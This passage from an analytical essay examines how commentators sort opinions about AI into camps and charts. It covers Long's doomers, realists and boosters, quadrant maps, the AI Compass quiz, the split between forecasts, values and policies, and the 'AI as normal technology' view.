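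Even the direction of this change is uncertain. The voting system broke down at the end, so the organizers collected the second vote by email, and von Wendt noted that nobody outside knew how many people had replied. Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing can't show how many people changed their minds, because opposite changes cancel out. The vote also had only two options, so someone who agreed with LeCun that superhuman AI is coming and will be safe voted the same way as someone who agreed with Mitchell that it isn't coming.

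Von Wendt, who sided with Bengio and Tegmark and called himself "heavily biased", suspected that Mitchell and LeCun had benefited from disagreeing with each other. He thought Mitchell dismissed the risk so completely that LeCun seemed to hold a middle position, which undecided people could adopt. He called this highly speculative, but suggested that pairing Bengio with somebody like Yudkowsky might work better next time.

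### Three questions and six positions

It is possible to test how much of the debate Long's three camps cover by reducing his framework to three yes-or-no questions:

- R: does AI pose serious risks of some kind?
- X: is existential risk a priority now?
- A: is AGI near?

Three yes-or-no questions give eight combinations of answers. The two that answer yes to X and no to R are incoherent, because anyone who thinks existential risk is a priority must also think AI poses a serious risk. Long names three of the remaining six. In the table, 1 means yes and 0 means no.

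| R | X | A | View | Long's name for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | AGI is near and could end humanity | doomers |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | AI is dangerous now, and AGI is a distraction | realists |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | AGI is near and the dangers are manageable | boosters |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | AI is neither near AGI nor especially dangerous | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | AGI is near and dangerous, but not chiefly through extinction | none |
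| 1 | 1 | 0 | AI is an existential danger, but a distant one | none |

Some people fit the named rows. Tegmark told Griffiths that superhuman AI was "very imminent" and that people could get wiped out, so he answers 1,1,1. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Long listed as a realist, was still giving the realist answers three years later. His *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) says that AI is already causing harm, but that machines are not trying to take over the world and won't be anytime soon. He also blamed doomers for making the leading AI companies richer, since investors "toss in billions more" whenever someone predicts that AI will kill everyone. This concern with who holds power fits Long's description of realists.

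The first of the unnamed positions, 0,0,0, came up in the comments on Long's post. Stefan Schubert posted a two-by-two chart of how fast AI is moving toward AGI and how risky it is. Doomers, boosters and realists filled three corners. Long couldn't think of anyone in the fourth, where AI is neither fast nor risky, so he asked who belonged there. Schubert replied that such people seldom join the debate because they find AI less important than everyone else does. He suggested calling them "sceptics".

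He offered one example, the economist Robin Hanson. In *Why not wait on AI risk?*, Hanson (2022) recalled that he had been part of the conversation about AI risk when it was just starting, as a relative skeptic. The conversation had since grown much larger, he wrote, "but I seem no longer part of it". In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that the AI boom of the time looked no different from earlier ones, and that AI risk took up far too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future. But *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes his forecast that "sometime in the next few centuries" the world economy will probably start to double every few months or faster, instead of every fifteen years. Schubert noted that Hanson expects some kind of AI to be enormously important eventually, so his three zeros apply only to the near future.

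Others who share the skeptics' priorities may be hard to find for the same reason. In *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, Robbins (2026) complained that elites are obsessed with the end of the world while most people have bigger problems. People with bigger problems have little reason to write about AI every week, so a mapmaker who collects names from the debate will probably find too few of them.

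Schubert's chart has a place for 0,0,0 but not for the other two missing positions, because it has no separate axis for existential risk. It would put people who answer 1,0,1 in the same corner as doomers. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that designs ways for the public to take part in decisions about technology, comes close to 1,0,1. In its profile on the Mozilla Data Collective, it warns that frontier AI systems are "advancing faster than our ability to govern them". The dangers it lists are concentrated power, lost democratic freedom and eroded pluralism. It gives no date for AGI, so its answer to A is a matter of interpretation. The believers in dominance from the previous section are a clearer case if they fear losing the race, since a rival's victory would be terrible for them but would not mean extinction.

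A person who answers 1,0,1 agrees with each of Long's camps on two of the three questions, while any two camps agree with each other on only one. All three camps could therefore regard her as an ally, and someone mapping the debate could put her in any of them.

The last position, 1,1,0, is common if "near" means within five years. LeCun told Griffiths that Hinton used to think human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away and had recently changed his estimate to perhaps 20. If LeCun was right, Hinton was warning about extinction in 2023 without expecting AGI especially soon. Bengio said he didn't know when smarter-than-human AI would come, but that people needed to start working on the danger "whether it's three years or 30 years". On Schubert's chart, someone who took the danger seriously but thought AGI was far away would land in the same corner as the realists, who think talk of extinction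 is a distraction.

### How near is near?

Long's wording of the question about AGI varies. In his summary, doomers and boosters agree that AGI is "a real possibility in the next few years". In one of his imagined debates, they agree that it is likely in the next five. Bengio could accept the first version, because he thought the missing ingredients might be only a few years away, but he wouldn't commit to the second. He therefore counts as a doomer only under the first wording, and the position he holds under the second has no name.

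LeCun is even harder to place. Long treats him as a booster, but a commenter objected that LeCun considers large language models an "off-ramp" on the road to AI and thinks AGI is still a long way off. LeCun told Griffiths that these models lack essential components and that AI would not take over the world "anytime soon", but von Wendt's table lists him as accepting that superintelligence is possible in the foreseeable future. If A means that AGI is likely within five years, LeCun's answers may be 0,0,0, in which case he doesn't fit Long's definition of a booster, even though he is the booster in Long's main example.

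The answers also change over time. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, describes how forecasts of AGI moved much closer in early 2025, after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, then moved even further away than before in the second half of the year. A doomer who followed both shifts could have gone from 1,1,0 to 1,1,1 and back within a year without changing her mind about the danger.

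X also needs careful wording. The Munk motion was about whether AI poses an existential threat at all, whereas X is about whether that threat is a priority. After the debate, Long heard an interview in which Mitchell acknowledged that existential risk was possible but considered it less important than other issues. Mitchell can therefore answer no to X without claiming that the risk is zero.

### Why Long kept three camps

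Another commenter proposed two different axes, worry about existential risk and worry about AI and power. The commenter described Bengio as fairly concerned about both, and Yudkowsky as extremely concerned about the first but fairly relaxed about the second, though they later had doubts about using Yudkowsky as an example. Bengio did express the second worry at an event reported in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Building the Field of Democratic AI*, where he warned that advances in AI would give a lot of power to whoever controls the systems and asked how democracy could survive that. Long's framework treats such concerns as typical of realists.

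The same commenter pointed out that Long had no camp for leaders of AI labs who warn about AI and build it anyway. Long agreed that he needed to think more about them, and wondered whether he should draw a two-by-two grid himself. But he was writing for "smart friends and family members" who wanted a basic idea of what was going on, so he preferred fewer groups, even at the risk of oversimplifying.

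This is a reasonable defense of an introduction, because a newcomer who remembers that LeCun and Mitchell disagree with Bengio for different reasons has learned something she couldn't have learned from the Munk audience's vote. It is less convincing as a defense of sorting people, and Long conceded that he should have distinguished better between positions and the people who hold them. When a friend who had read a draft asked which group Long belonged to, he realized that his answer changed from day to day.

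### Participation, safety and progress

One reader told Long that his three sides matched an existing scheme, the "transformative technology trilemma", which Long had not heard of. It comes from the white paper that Siddarth, Huang and Wang wrote to launch the Collective Intelligence Project. They argue that people who think about powerful technology tend to assume they must give up one of three goals: public participation, safety, or progress in the technology's capabilities.

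The Collective Intelligence Project's white paper describes three ways of failing to combine progress, safety and participation. "Capitalist acceleration" sacrifices safety for progress and leaves the public to participate as customers and investors. "Authoritarian technocracy" sacrifices participation for safety by trusting only a few companies or states with advanced technology. "Shared stagnation" sacrifices progress for participation, out of concern about problems such as inequality and discrimination. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth attributes these choices to market-minded builders, risk-averse technocrats and democrats who put participation first.

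The builders resemble Long's boosters, and the democrats resemble realists like Gebru, but hardly those like Lind. The technocrats are a poor match for doomers. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development everywhere, which would sacrifice progress for safety. The pause letter proposed the same sacrifice, at least for six months, but the trilemma doesn't name that choice. The white paper names three of the six possible ways to sacrifice one of its three goals for another, the same proportion as in Long's framework.

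The two schemes also describe different kinds of disagreement. Long's camps disagree partly about facts, and the arrival of AGI would prove some of them wrong about its timing. The trilemma concerns goals that most people share to some degree, and its inventors think better institutions could serve all three. For example, they propose citizens' assemblies on how companies should release language models, and companies that cap their investors' returns. Such institutions might help a realist and a booster agree on who should control AI, but would not settle whether Mitchell or LeCun was right about how powerful AI will become.

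## Which axes do the charts use, and what do they measure?

A quadrant chart, such as Stefan Schubert's chart of speed against risk, can separate people whom a single line would group together. But after scoring each person on both axes, the mapmaker splits each axis in two and names the four quadrants, and those names leave out most of the information in the scores.

### What four fields leave out

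Suppose a chart has one scale for how powerful someone expects AI to become and another for how dangerous. Both run from 0 to 10 and are split at 5, which creates four camps. Person A scores 5.1 on each scale, B scores 9.5 on each, and C scores 4.9 on each. A and B belong to the same camp even though they are about 6.2 points apart on the chart. A and C are only about 0.3 points apart, but their camps are in opposite corners. Someone who saw only the camp names would wrongly conclude that A's views are closer to B's than to C's.

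A may land in a different camp if they retake the questionnaire next week, since people rarely answer the same way twice. Suppose each score can be off by up to half a point in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely and the two errors independent. A would then have a 40 percent chance of scoring below 5 on each scale, and a 36 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6) of staying in the same field, while B would always stay in the same field.

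The result also depends on where the mapmaker draws the dividing lines. Moving both lines to 4.5 would put all three people in one camp. Drawing them at the median would put half the people on each side of each line. But "worried" would then mean more worried than most people on the chart, so adding ten unworried venture capitalists could move C to the worried side.

A chart that shows each person as a dot avoids much of this problem, because readers can see that A is close to C. The problem arises when people quote only the name of the field where a dot falls and leave out the dot itself.

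*IEEE Spectrum*'s 2023 scorecard had no fields, and its totals don't show how the experts' views overlapped. Of the 22 experts, The Decoder counted eight who thought language models can lead to AGI and four who thought AGI could bring catastrophe. Between 10 and 14 experts held neither view, depending on how many held both.

Even individual answers are easy to misread. Someone who says language models won't lead to AGI may expect AGI from a different technique, as LeCun does. Someone who thinks AGI is centuries away can still think it would be catastrophic.

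### Squares, lines and horseshoes

People were drawing AI charts before the pause letter made the argument famous. In a June 2022 list of links on his blog Astral Codex Ten, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander mentioned "several AI political compasses going around". He liked best the one by Rob Bensinger of Yudkowsky's institute. All of them are modeled on The Political Compass, a website that places visitors on an economic axis and a social one.

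A 2024 chart by Murray plots timeframe against appetite for risk. If timeframe means when someone expects powerful AI, the pair is useful because it separates a person's forecast from how much risk they will accept. Two people who both expect AGI by 2030 may disagree about how much risk humanity should take with it, and better evidence about the date would not settle that disagreement.

The policy analyst Adam Thierer (2024) drew a square with optimists and skeptics on one axis and realists and absolutists on the other, then redrew it as a line and as a horseshoe. In the square, optimistic and skeptical absolutists are neighbors because they differ on only one axis. On a line from optimism to skepticism, they go at opposite ends. A horseshoe bends those ends toward each other, which implies that the absolutists share something the moderates lack, but it doesn't label the second axis, so readers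 have to guess what they share.

The newsletter *From the New World* argues that the most important division is over whether AI has spiritual significance. It puts LeCun on the secular side and Hinton with people who expect something like the end of days. This axis groups hardcore accelerationists with doomers, and the two do tend to agree that AI will matter enormously. But Hinton's 2023 warning was about machines becoming more intelligent than people, so his place on the axis reflects the writer's interpretation of him, whereas *IEEE Spectrum* used questions that experts could answer for themselves.

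### The AI Compass

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, remarked that there might be room for "one of those political compass style quizzes" about AI. Imperfect's *ai compass tests* quotes the remark and lists some that already existed. By the end of June 2026, someone using the name bambamramfan had made another, with 29 questions and 30 archetypes, each with a well-known person as its "patron saint". Willison (2026), in *The AI Compass*, reported that he took the quiz and came out as "The Garage Tinkerer", whose patron saint is Willison himself.

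The AI Compass quiz has a horizontal axis that runs from overhyped to transformative and a vertical axis that runs from bad to good. disassociated's *Use the AI compass to chart your AI archetype* (2026) names several of the quiz's archetypes, including the Luddite, the conscientious objector, the doomsday prepper and the prophet. Boing Boing's *The AI compass tells you what flavor Basilisk food you are* compares the quiz to a cross between The Political Compass and the Myers-Briggs personality test.

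The quiz turns each person's answers into two scores, one for "impact" (how transformative they think AI is) and one for "valence" (how good they think it is). In Imperfect's *graham-pilled toward ai*, a blogger scored +4.3 for impact and +4.9 for valence. This made them "The Venture Capitalist", whose patron saint is Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator. The blogger worked out from the chart that these scores were slightly higher than Graham's own.

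The simplest scoring method assigns points to each answer, averages them for each axis, and looks up which archetype covers the resulting position. Under that method, each answer counts for more in a shorter quiz. Version 11 of the AI Compass, which the Imperfect blogger took, had only 15 questions, so a single answer would count for almost twice as much as it would have when Willison took the quiz. People comparing archetypes may also have taken different versions.

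With 30 archetypes instead of four fields, A and B, who were 6.2 points apart in the invented example, would no longer share a name. But more archetypes also mean more borders. If a mapmaker divided the same 10-by-10 square into 30 equal boxes, six across and five down, 70 percent of the square would lie within half a point of a border, compared with 19 percent when there are four fields. Boing Boing's writer landed on the border between "The Shrug" and "The Skeptic", and a slightly different answer might have put the writer in one or the other.

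Even so, the two descriptions differ a good deal, since one is about not caring much and the other is about doubt. Many of the archetypes include details that no pair of scores could reveal. The Venture Capitalist has portfolio companies and writes essays about why doubters lack vision. The blogger who got this result said a venture capitalist's income would be welcome, and thought the description made too much of importance and hype. FlowingData, a statistician's blog about charts, reported a result near the middle of the square, "The Org Chart Survivor", who has been made "AI Lead" at work on top of an actual job and has given up explaining to management what AI can do. The specific details make the description funny, but they will often be wrong, because plenty of people with middling views of AI have no such job.

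### Has anyone checked the results?

Critics of the AI Compass asked whether its maker had tested it on a large group of people, or had imagined how famous people would answer and arranged the archetypes around them. FlowingData suspected that AI had made both the quiz and the classifications. AI authorship would be a reason to want evidence that the scores match what people believe, though it wouldn't by itself make the quiz wrong.

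To calibrate a quiz like this, its maker could give it to several hundred people whose views are known from longer interviews, then check whether people with similar views get similar scores and whether each person gets roughly the same score a month later. The patron saints could take it too. Willison's result is encouraging, since a quiz that assigned its 30 archetypes at random would have had only a 1 in 30 chance of matching him with himself. But he is only one of the 30 patron saints, and any who were matched with someone else may have been less likely to post their results.

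Other people were less satisfied. One writer, at *disassociated*, got "The True Believer", whose patron saint is Anthropic philosopher Amanda Askell, and wasn't sure they agreed. Doug Belshaw got the same archetype and explained his doubts in *I wouldn't call myself a 'true believer'*. He thinks AI is more useful and consequential than blockchain and lets people do things they couldn't before. But he also wants governments to regulate it better, and he worries about data centers straining local communities and, above all, about surveillance while the far right is growing.

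Belshaw's score could be accurate. If he thinks AI is important and does more good than harm, he belongs somewhere in the upper right of the chart. But the name "true believer" also implies that he has faith in AI, and his concern about surveillance shows that he doesn't. Testing the scores for accuracy would miss this problem, because it comes from the name.

### Overhyped or transformative

The horizontal axis of the AI Compass treats "overhyped" and "transformative" as opposites, but a technology can be both. The internet was overhyped in 1999 and went on to transform most people's lives. AI is overhyped if it falls short of what its promoters say, and it could do that and still change the world a great deal. Someone who expects AI to change work as much as electricity did, but thinks the people selling it promise far more, would have to give up one opinion or choose a position near the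 middle.

The axes also aren't as independent as a square chart makes them look. If AI turns out to do very little, it can't do much good or much harm. If people judged AI only by its consequences, the possible opinions would form a wedge, narrow at the overhyped end and wide at the transformative end. People who think AI is both overhyped and very bad must object to something other than its consequences, or think that a weak technology can do great damage when people trust it too much. For example, a hiring program that can't judge applicants does more harm if companies believe it can. Both views are common among AI ethicists.

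### What "bad" can mean

The vertical axis combines separate concerns about AI, as three hypothetical people illustrate. The first thinks AI does serious harm today through biased decisions and surveillance, but doesn't expect it to become much more powerful. The second is happy with today's AI but fears that a later system will escape human control. The third objects that companies trained AI on artists' work without asking, and would object even if the product were harmless and useful.

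Suppose a quiz maker scores present effects, future danger and moral objections from −10 to +10 and averages them. One person scores −9, 0 and 0, a second scores 0, −9 and 0, and a third scores 0, 0 and −9. All three average −3. Someone who thinks AI is wonderful now (+9), expects it to end in catastrophe (−9) and therefore thinks building it is wrong (−9) also averages −3.

These people would change their minds for different reasons. Audits showing that AI decisions were fair might satisfy the first, and a reliable method of alignment might satisfy the second. The third would want consent and payment for the artists, and neither audits nor alignment would change her mind. A politician who saw only that they all scored −3 would not know what to offer them.

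The word "good" has a similar problem, because people disagree about which futures are good. In his Cosmos Institute essay, McCord describes some effective accelerationists who see nothing special about human beings and think handing over to machines may be necessary. Such a person could agree with a doomer that AI will replace humanity, but welcome it. Critics of the AI Compass complained that its answer options confuse prediction with ethics and leave little room for indifference or resignation. One quiz question combines whether AIs are conscious with whether people have responsibilities toward them. It has no answer for somebody who thinks AIs might be conscious but that people owe them nothing, which is how many people think about farm animals.

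A person can also see great danger in a technology without thinking it bad overall. Slow Boring, the newsletter of the journalist Matthew Yglesias, points out that nobody calls people who want to regulate power companies "electricity doomers". An unregulated electricity industry would cause terrible pollution and many deaths, but nearly everyone is still glad to have electricity.

### Maps with more than two questions

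One remedy is to ask more questions and combine fewer of the answers. In *AI Views Snapshots*, Bensinger (2023) complained that arguments on Twitter had become attempts to find out whether someone belonged to the "Rightthink Tribe" or the "Wrongthink Tribe". He asked for concrete claims and probabilities instead. He made an image with questions about AI for people to fill in and post, and warned them that seeing his answers first might influence theirs.

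Bensinger's form avoids most of the problems above. It doesn't combine a fear of extinction and a complaint about copyright into a single score, and it doesn't label anyone. The drawback is that a newcomer who has read 20 completed forms still has to work out which people agree with each other. Bensinger also admitted that he had left out many important questions, and offered the form as a way to start a conversation. By June 2024 he was drawing a map again.

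Bristow and colleagues reproduce that map along with three others that go beyond the two camps of ethics and safety. The earliest is *Mapping the Discourse on AI Safety & Ethics*, which Değer Turan, Colleen McKenzie and Oliver Klingefjord of the AI Objectives Institute published in April 2023. The other two, by McCord and by the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch, are from January 2024. Bristow and colleagues knew of no attempt to map the whole space of opinion. They also adapt a chart by Emma Bluemke that shows many separate axes on which people differ.

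No chart shows every disagreement, because there would be too many combinations of views to draw. In their text, Bristow and colleagues name nine issues that divide people, such as whether AI will soon do most economically useful tasks and whether the power of AI companies is antidemocratic. If each issue had only two possible answers, there would be 2⁹, or 512, combinations. Probably nobody holds most of these, since some answers tend to go together, but finding out which ones would take a survey.

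McCord's map plots schools of thought rather than individuals. He calls them ideal types and says they overlap considerably. In his description for the Cosmos Institute, the vertical axis runs from optimism at the top to pessimism at the bottom, and movements on the left are "means-oriented". The right is presumably for people who, like McCord, ask what technology is for. He distinguishes rationalism, longtermism and effective altruism within pessimism. He also distinguishes two optimistic groups of accelerationists, those who see AI as a tool for human wants and those who see it as nature's next step.

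The map also shows each school's influence, measured in money. McCord first credited existential pessimism with $883 million of economic activity over ten years, then raised this to about $1.5 billion after learning of unreported gifts. The estimate rose by 70 percent even though nobody's beliefs had changed. Money is a reasonable measure of how much research a school can pay for, but a poor measure of how many people believe in it.

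"Pessimism" was the most disputed label. One reader commented on the Cosmos Institute essay that McCord had misrepresented AI safety, because most of the field's founders were extremely optimistic about technology and many still were. McCord partly agrees, describing rationalists as hoping to overcome suffering and death, so he and the reader may agree about the facts. The founders were optimistic about what AI could do for people but pessimistic about whether anyone would manage to control it, and a single vertical axis combines both attitudes.

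### Forecasts, values and policies

Most of these axes are easier to understand when sorted by whether they measure disagreement about forecasts, values or policy. A forecast is a belief about what will happen, which events may eventually prove right or wrong. A value is a belief about what matters or how much risk is acceptable. A policy preference is a view about what governments or companies should do.

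Two smaller quizzes each use two axes. *ai compass tests* describes the AI Future Compass, which has 20 questions and had collected almost 600 anonymous responses. One axis measures whether respondents think AI will be existentially beneficial or dangerous, and the other measures whether they think human institutions will handle it safely. *AI Safety Compass* has 40 questions, with one axis for attitudes to alignment and another for whether AI should be open or closed source.

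| Map | Axis | What the axis records |
|---|---|---|
| *IEEE Spectrum* | whether language models can lead to AGI | forecast |
| *IEEE Spectrum* | whether AGI could bring catastrophe | forecast |
| Schubert | how fast AI is moving toward AGI | forecast |
| Schubert | how risky AI is | forecast, plus a value (which harms count) |
| Murray | timeframe | forecast |
| Murray | appetite for risk | value |
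| Thierer | optimist to skeptic | mainly forecast |
| Thierer | realist to absolutist | how firmly someone holds a view |
| AI Compass | overhyped to transformative | forecast, plus an opinion of AI's promoters |
| AI Compass | bad to good | forecast and value |
| AI Future Compass | beneficial to dangerous | forecast |
| AI Future Compass | whether institutions will cope | forecast |
| *AI Safety Compass* | "No Alignment" to "Pro Alignment" | forecast and policy |
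| *AI Safety Compass* | closed to open source | policy |
| Cosmos Institute | pessimism to optimism | mainly forecast |
| Cosmos Institute | means-oriented or not | value |

Forecasts are the most common kind of axis in the table, though some are easy to mistake for something else. The AI Future Compass calls its second axis "governance", but it measures whether people expect governments to handle AI well, which is a prediction. A libertarian and a socialist might both expect governments to fail but want opposite responses.

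The alignment axis of *AI Safety Compass* runs from being skeptical of AI's risks to giving priority to safety research. This combines two questions, how large the risks are and how much priority the research should get, and a person's answer to one doesn't determine their answer to the other. Yudkowsky is not at all skeptical of the risks, but he wants to shut AI development down because he doubts that researchers will solve alignment in time. A cautious engineer might put the risk at 1 percent and still want far more money for safety research, as people do with bridges and aircraft.

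Policy preferences are a poor guide to forecasts because they also depend on values. Suppose people support a pause in AI development whenever the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by how many times worse a catastrophe would be than the delay, exceeds 1. One person puts the probability at 5 percent and thinks a catastrophe would be 100 times worse, so her result is 5 and she supports the pause. Her neighbor also says 5 percent, but he expects the delay to hold up medicines that would save millions of lives. He thinks a catastrophe would be only 10 times worse than that, so his result is 0.5 and he opposes the pause. A third person puts the probability at 0.5 percent but thinks a catastrophe would be 1,000 times worse, and so supports the pause as strongly as the first. A chart of policies would group the first person with the third, even though a chart of forecasts would group her with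 her neighbor.

McCord attributes an extreme version of this reasoning to effective altruists. If the loss is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite. Forecasts then no longer affect the decision, and the only way to disagree is to reject the claim that the loss is infinite, as McCord does.

The Astral Codex Ten index page *Rob Bensinger* quotes a participant in a 2023 debate on pausing AI who came away convinced that "the vast majority" of the differences were about forecasts. In the participant's account, people who were optimistic about alignment opposed a pause, while most pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. The participant found this heartening because evidence would keep arriving and might eventually bring the two sides together.

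But people who come to debate a pause already agree that catastrophe is the main issue. Others oppose AI because of lost jobs or copyright, reasons the participant mentioned only to contrast them with safety. Evidence that alignment works would not address an illustrator's objection to the use of her drawings. Bristow and colleagues found that ethicists and safety researchers differ in their values as well as in their estimates of the danger.

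A few of the nine issues that Bristow and colleagues list fit none of the three headings. One is the conceptual question of whether anyone can quantify intelligence. Another is whether AI companies profit from talk of extinction, a question about the present that a researcher could investigate. A third is how much control people have over the direction of technology, and how much competition determines it. Two people who disagree about this could share every forecast about AI's abilities and every value, yet one might campaign for a treaty while the other thinks campaigning is pointless. Of the axes in the table, only the one about whether institutions will cope might distinguish them.

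## Where do people who doubt AI's capabilities belong?

Maps of the AI debate disagree about where capability skeptics belong. In 2023, the Washington Post's guide put them among the ethicists and Long put them among his realists, while newer maps by Morris and internetofbugs give them a place of their own. *A guide to the AI tribes*, a primer for journalists that covers events up to December 2025, mentions academics who doubt that AGI is coming soon but doesn't count them as a tribe because they "lack a shared, passionate ideology about AI's future".

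People who doubt something don't have to agree about anything else, and the word "skeptic" covers at least four doubts:

- about methods: the current way of building AI, mainly with large language models, will not lead to AGI
- about diffusion: AI may become very capable, but people and institutions will take decades to put it to full use
- about value: companies and investors promise or pay more for AI than it is worth
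- about existential risk: the risk doesn't exist, or is too small to matter now

A person can hold one of these doubts and reject others. Andreessen dismisses existential risk but expects AI to transform medicine and education. Bengio thought in 2023 that AI still lacked some ingredients, but he argued at the Munk Debate that it poses an existential threat. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly even if its abilities grow fast. Sébastien Krier of Google DeepMind expressed doubt only about AI's value when he said that solving an old problem in pure mathematics doesn't immediately widen a company's profit margins.

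Yann LeCun holds three of the four views. In July 2026 he told a conference in Paris that language models are useful but won't lead to real intelligence (Dina 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). He said they handle sequences of symbols well, but that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. A month earlier he had warned of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI labs raise their prices (Constantin 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). In October he told an interviewer he wasn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

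Yet LeCun left Meta to found an AI company, AMI Labs, with a reported $1 billion from investors. It is building "world models", which are meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. He plainly thinks machines can become much more intelligent, but he doubts his competitors' method and now has a commercial reason to doubt it.

### "We're not AI skeptics"

Narayanan and Kapoor are the hardest people to place. They became known for their book *AI Snake Oil*, whose title suggests skepticism. But *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity in its second sentence. They meant "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and a prescription for how people should treat it.

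In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages. Narayanan's slides of the same title give an example of each. Invention produces a method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In the third stage, early adopters use the product to make simple apps. In the fourth, adaptation, organizations, laws and habits change to make full use of it. Each stage has its own speed limit, and a better model speeds up only the first. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades.

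In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor addressed the many readers who had come round to their view after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them. These readers had probably misunderstood the view, they wrote, because its forecast of slow change never depended on AI progress stalling. For the same reason, a breakthrough announced the next day shouldn't make anyone doubt the forecast.

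Much of their evidence concerns the difference between having access to AI and using it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day. Most American doctors reported using AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to 12 percent in 2024. These figures show that adoption started slowly, but they are too old to show its current pace. More recently, Lee Vinsel made a similar claim when he told a meeting of historians in November 2026 that people are adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable". He posted the remarks on How to Think About Technology (2026) as *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*.

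Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think people can keep control of AI without first solving alignment, and that this doesn't look especially hard. They don't expect recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI, which does the same) to change this, because many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system. But they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens.

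They rightly point out that a reader can accept their economic argument and reject the one about safety, since the two hardly overlap. A hospital's procurement rules can slow its own use of AI, but not a hacker's, or an AI agent that has escaped its developers' control. So a person could expect offices to change over 30 years and still fear a catastrophe next year, and a chart with a single axis from "normal" to "superintelligent" can't show both views.

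"We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told a machine learning conference in Seoul, in a keynote he published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026). He compared AI's likely effects to those of the industrial revolution. The guide adds that people could mistake this view for skepticism only "in the Silicon Valley bubble."

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) charts people by how seriously they take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks that slow its effects. Many heads of AI companies share a corner with some of the industry's fiercest critics, because both groups think that AI's capabilities decide what happens to society. People who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed, and want technology to fit around them, are in the opposite corner. Kapoor and colleagues put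 themselves in the top right, where people take both power and bottlenecks seriously, and say that few others have done much thinking from that position. McCord and Hoffman also drew maps that present their own positions as the sensible ones.

*A guide to the AI tribes* calls the normal-technology view "canonical" but doesn't count it as a tribe, because nobody was hosting conferences, lobbying or spending millions to promote it. That reason is weaker now, since the post with the quadrant chart also announced a nonprofit, STABL, to do research based on the view.

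People on several sides dislike the word "normal". *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting something very much like AGI within a few decades, able to do much of what humans do, and objects to calling that "normal". *AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's effects arrive gradually at first, that doesn't show it is like earlier technologies. Critics of AI object too. Audrey Watters gave a talk on AI in education called *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026), and a legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore don't fit among the ethicists either, at least judging by their essay.

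### The rabbit and the duck

In Vox, Sigal Samuel called people who hold roughly this view "normalists". Her essay, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, compares them with Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who mean the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally. Soares told her that the chance of superintelligent AI killing everyone is "above 95 percent". He objected to the word "risk", comparing it to talking about "gravity risk" in a car heading for a cliff.

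Samuel trained in philosophy and usually finds it easy to compare an argument with its counterargument. This time she found each side convincing while she was reading it but could hardly consider both at once, as with the drawing that looks like either a rabbit or a duck. She concluded that she was comparing two worldviews, which she describes as combinations of assumptions, values, and ways of interpreting evidence and making predictions. Because these parts support one another, a faulty one is easy to miss.

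Samuel, Narayanan and Kapoor, and internetofbugs all accept that chatbots have encouraged people's delusions (so-called AI psychosis), but they use it to make different points. Samuel presents it as part of the doomers' case that developers can't reliably steer what they build, since nobody trained chatbots to do this and companies have struggled to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor cite it as the kind of surprise that follows when society adopts any powerful technology, while internetofbugs puts it first in a list of harms that deserve attention before any hypothetical future AI.

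Samuel's account explains why such people talk past each other, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their disagreement with doomers in nearly the same terms. But it makes the beliefs within each view look more tightly linked than they are. If a reader can accept the economic argument for normal technology without the safety argument, or the reverse, they don't have to choose between the two views as wholes. LeCun shares the normalists' calm about extinction but isn't much of a normalist himself, because his objection is to language models themselves.

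### A skeptic's own map

The blogger internetofbugs defines skeptics as people who want society to first prevent the harm AI is doing now, which includes disinformation, sexual images of people who never consented, invented citations in court cases, and faulty facial recognition. By this definition, a skeptic could expect AGI next year, as long as she wanted to deal with these harms first. Gebru would qualify. LeCun doubts AI's abilities far more than this definition requires, but nothing in his recent interviews suggests that he would put current harms first.

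On this map, cheerleaders are people with large audiences and trusted reputations who spread the doomers' story, or occasionally the accelerationists'. The blogger suspects that all three groups are one camp, and argues for this by extending the doomers' reasoning. On the blogger's account, no ban on superintelligence would cover every country, and nobody could verify one, because building an AI leaves no trace like the radiation from a nuclear test. If superintelligence is as dangerous as doomers say, the only defense against a hostile one would be a friendly one built first, so fear of AI would justify a race to build it.

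Yudkowsky would reject the last step of the blogger's argument. He thinks nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence friendly, so it makes no difference who builds it. The argument works better against people who fear AI in a rival's hands, such as the group Schneier and Sanders call "warriors".

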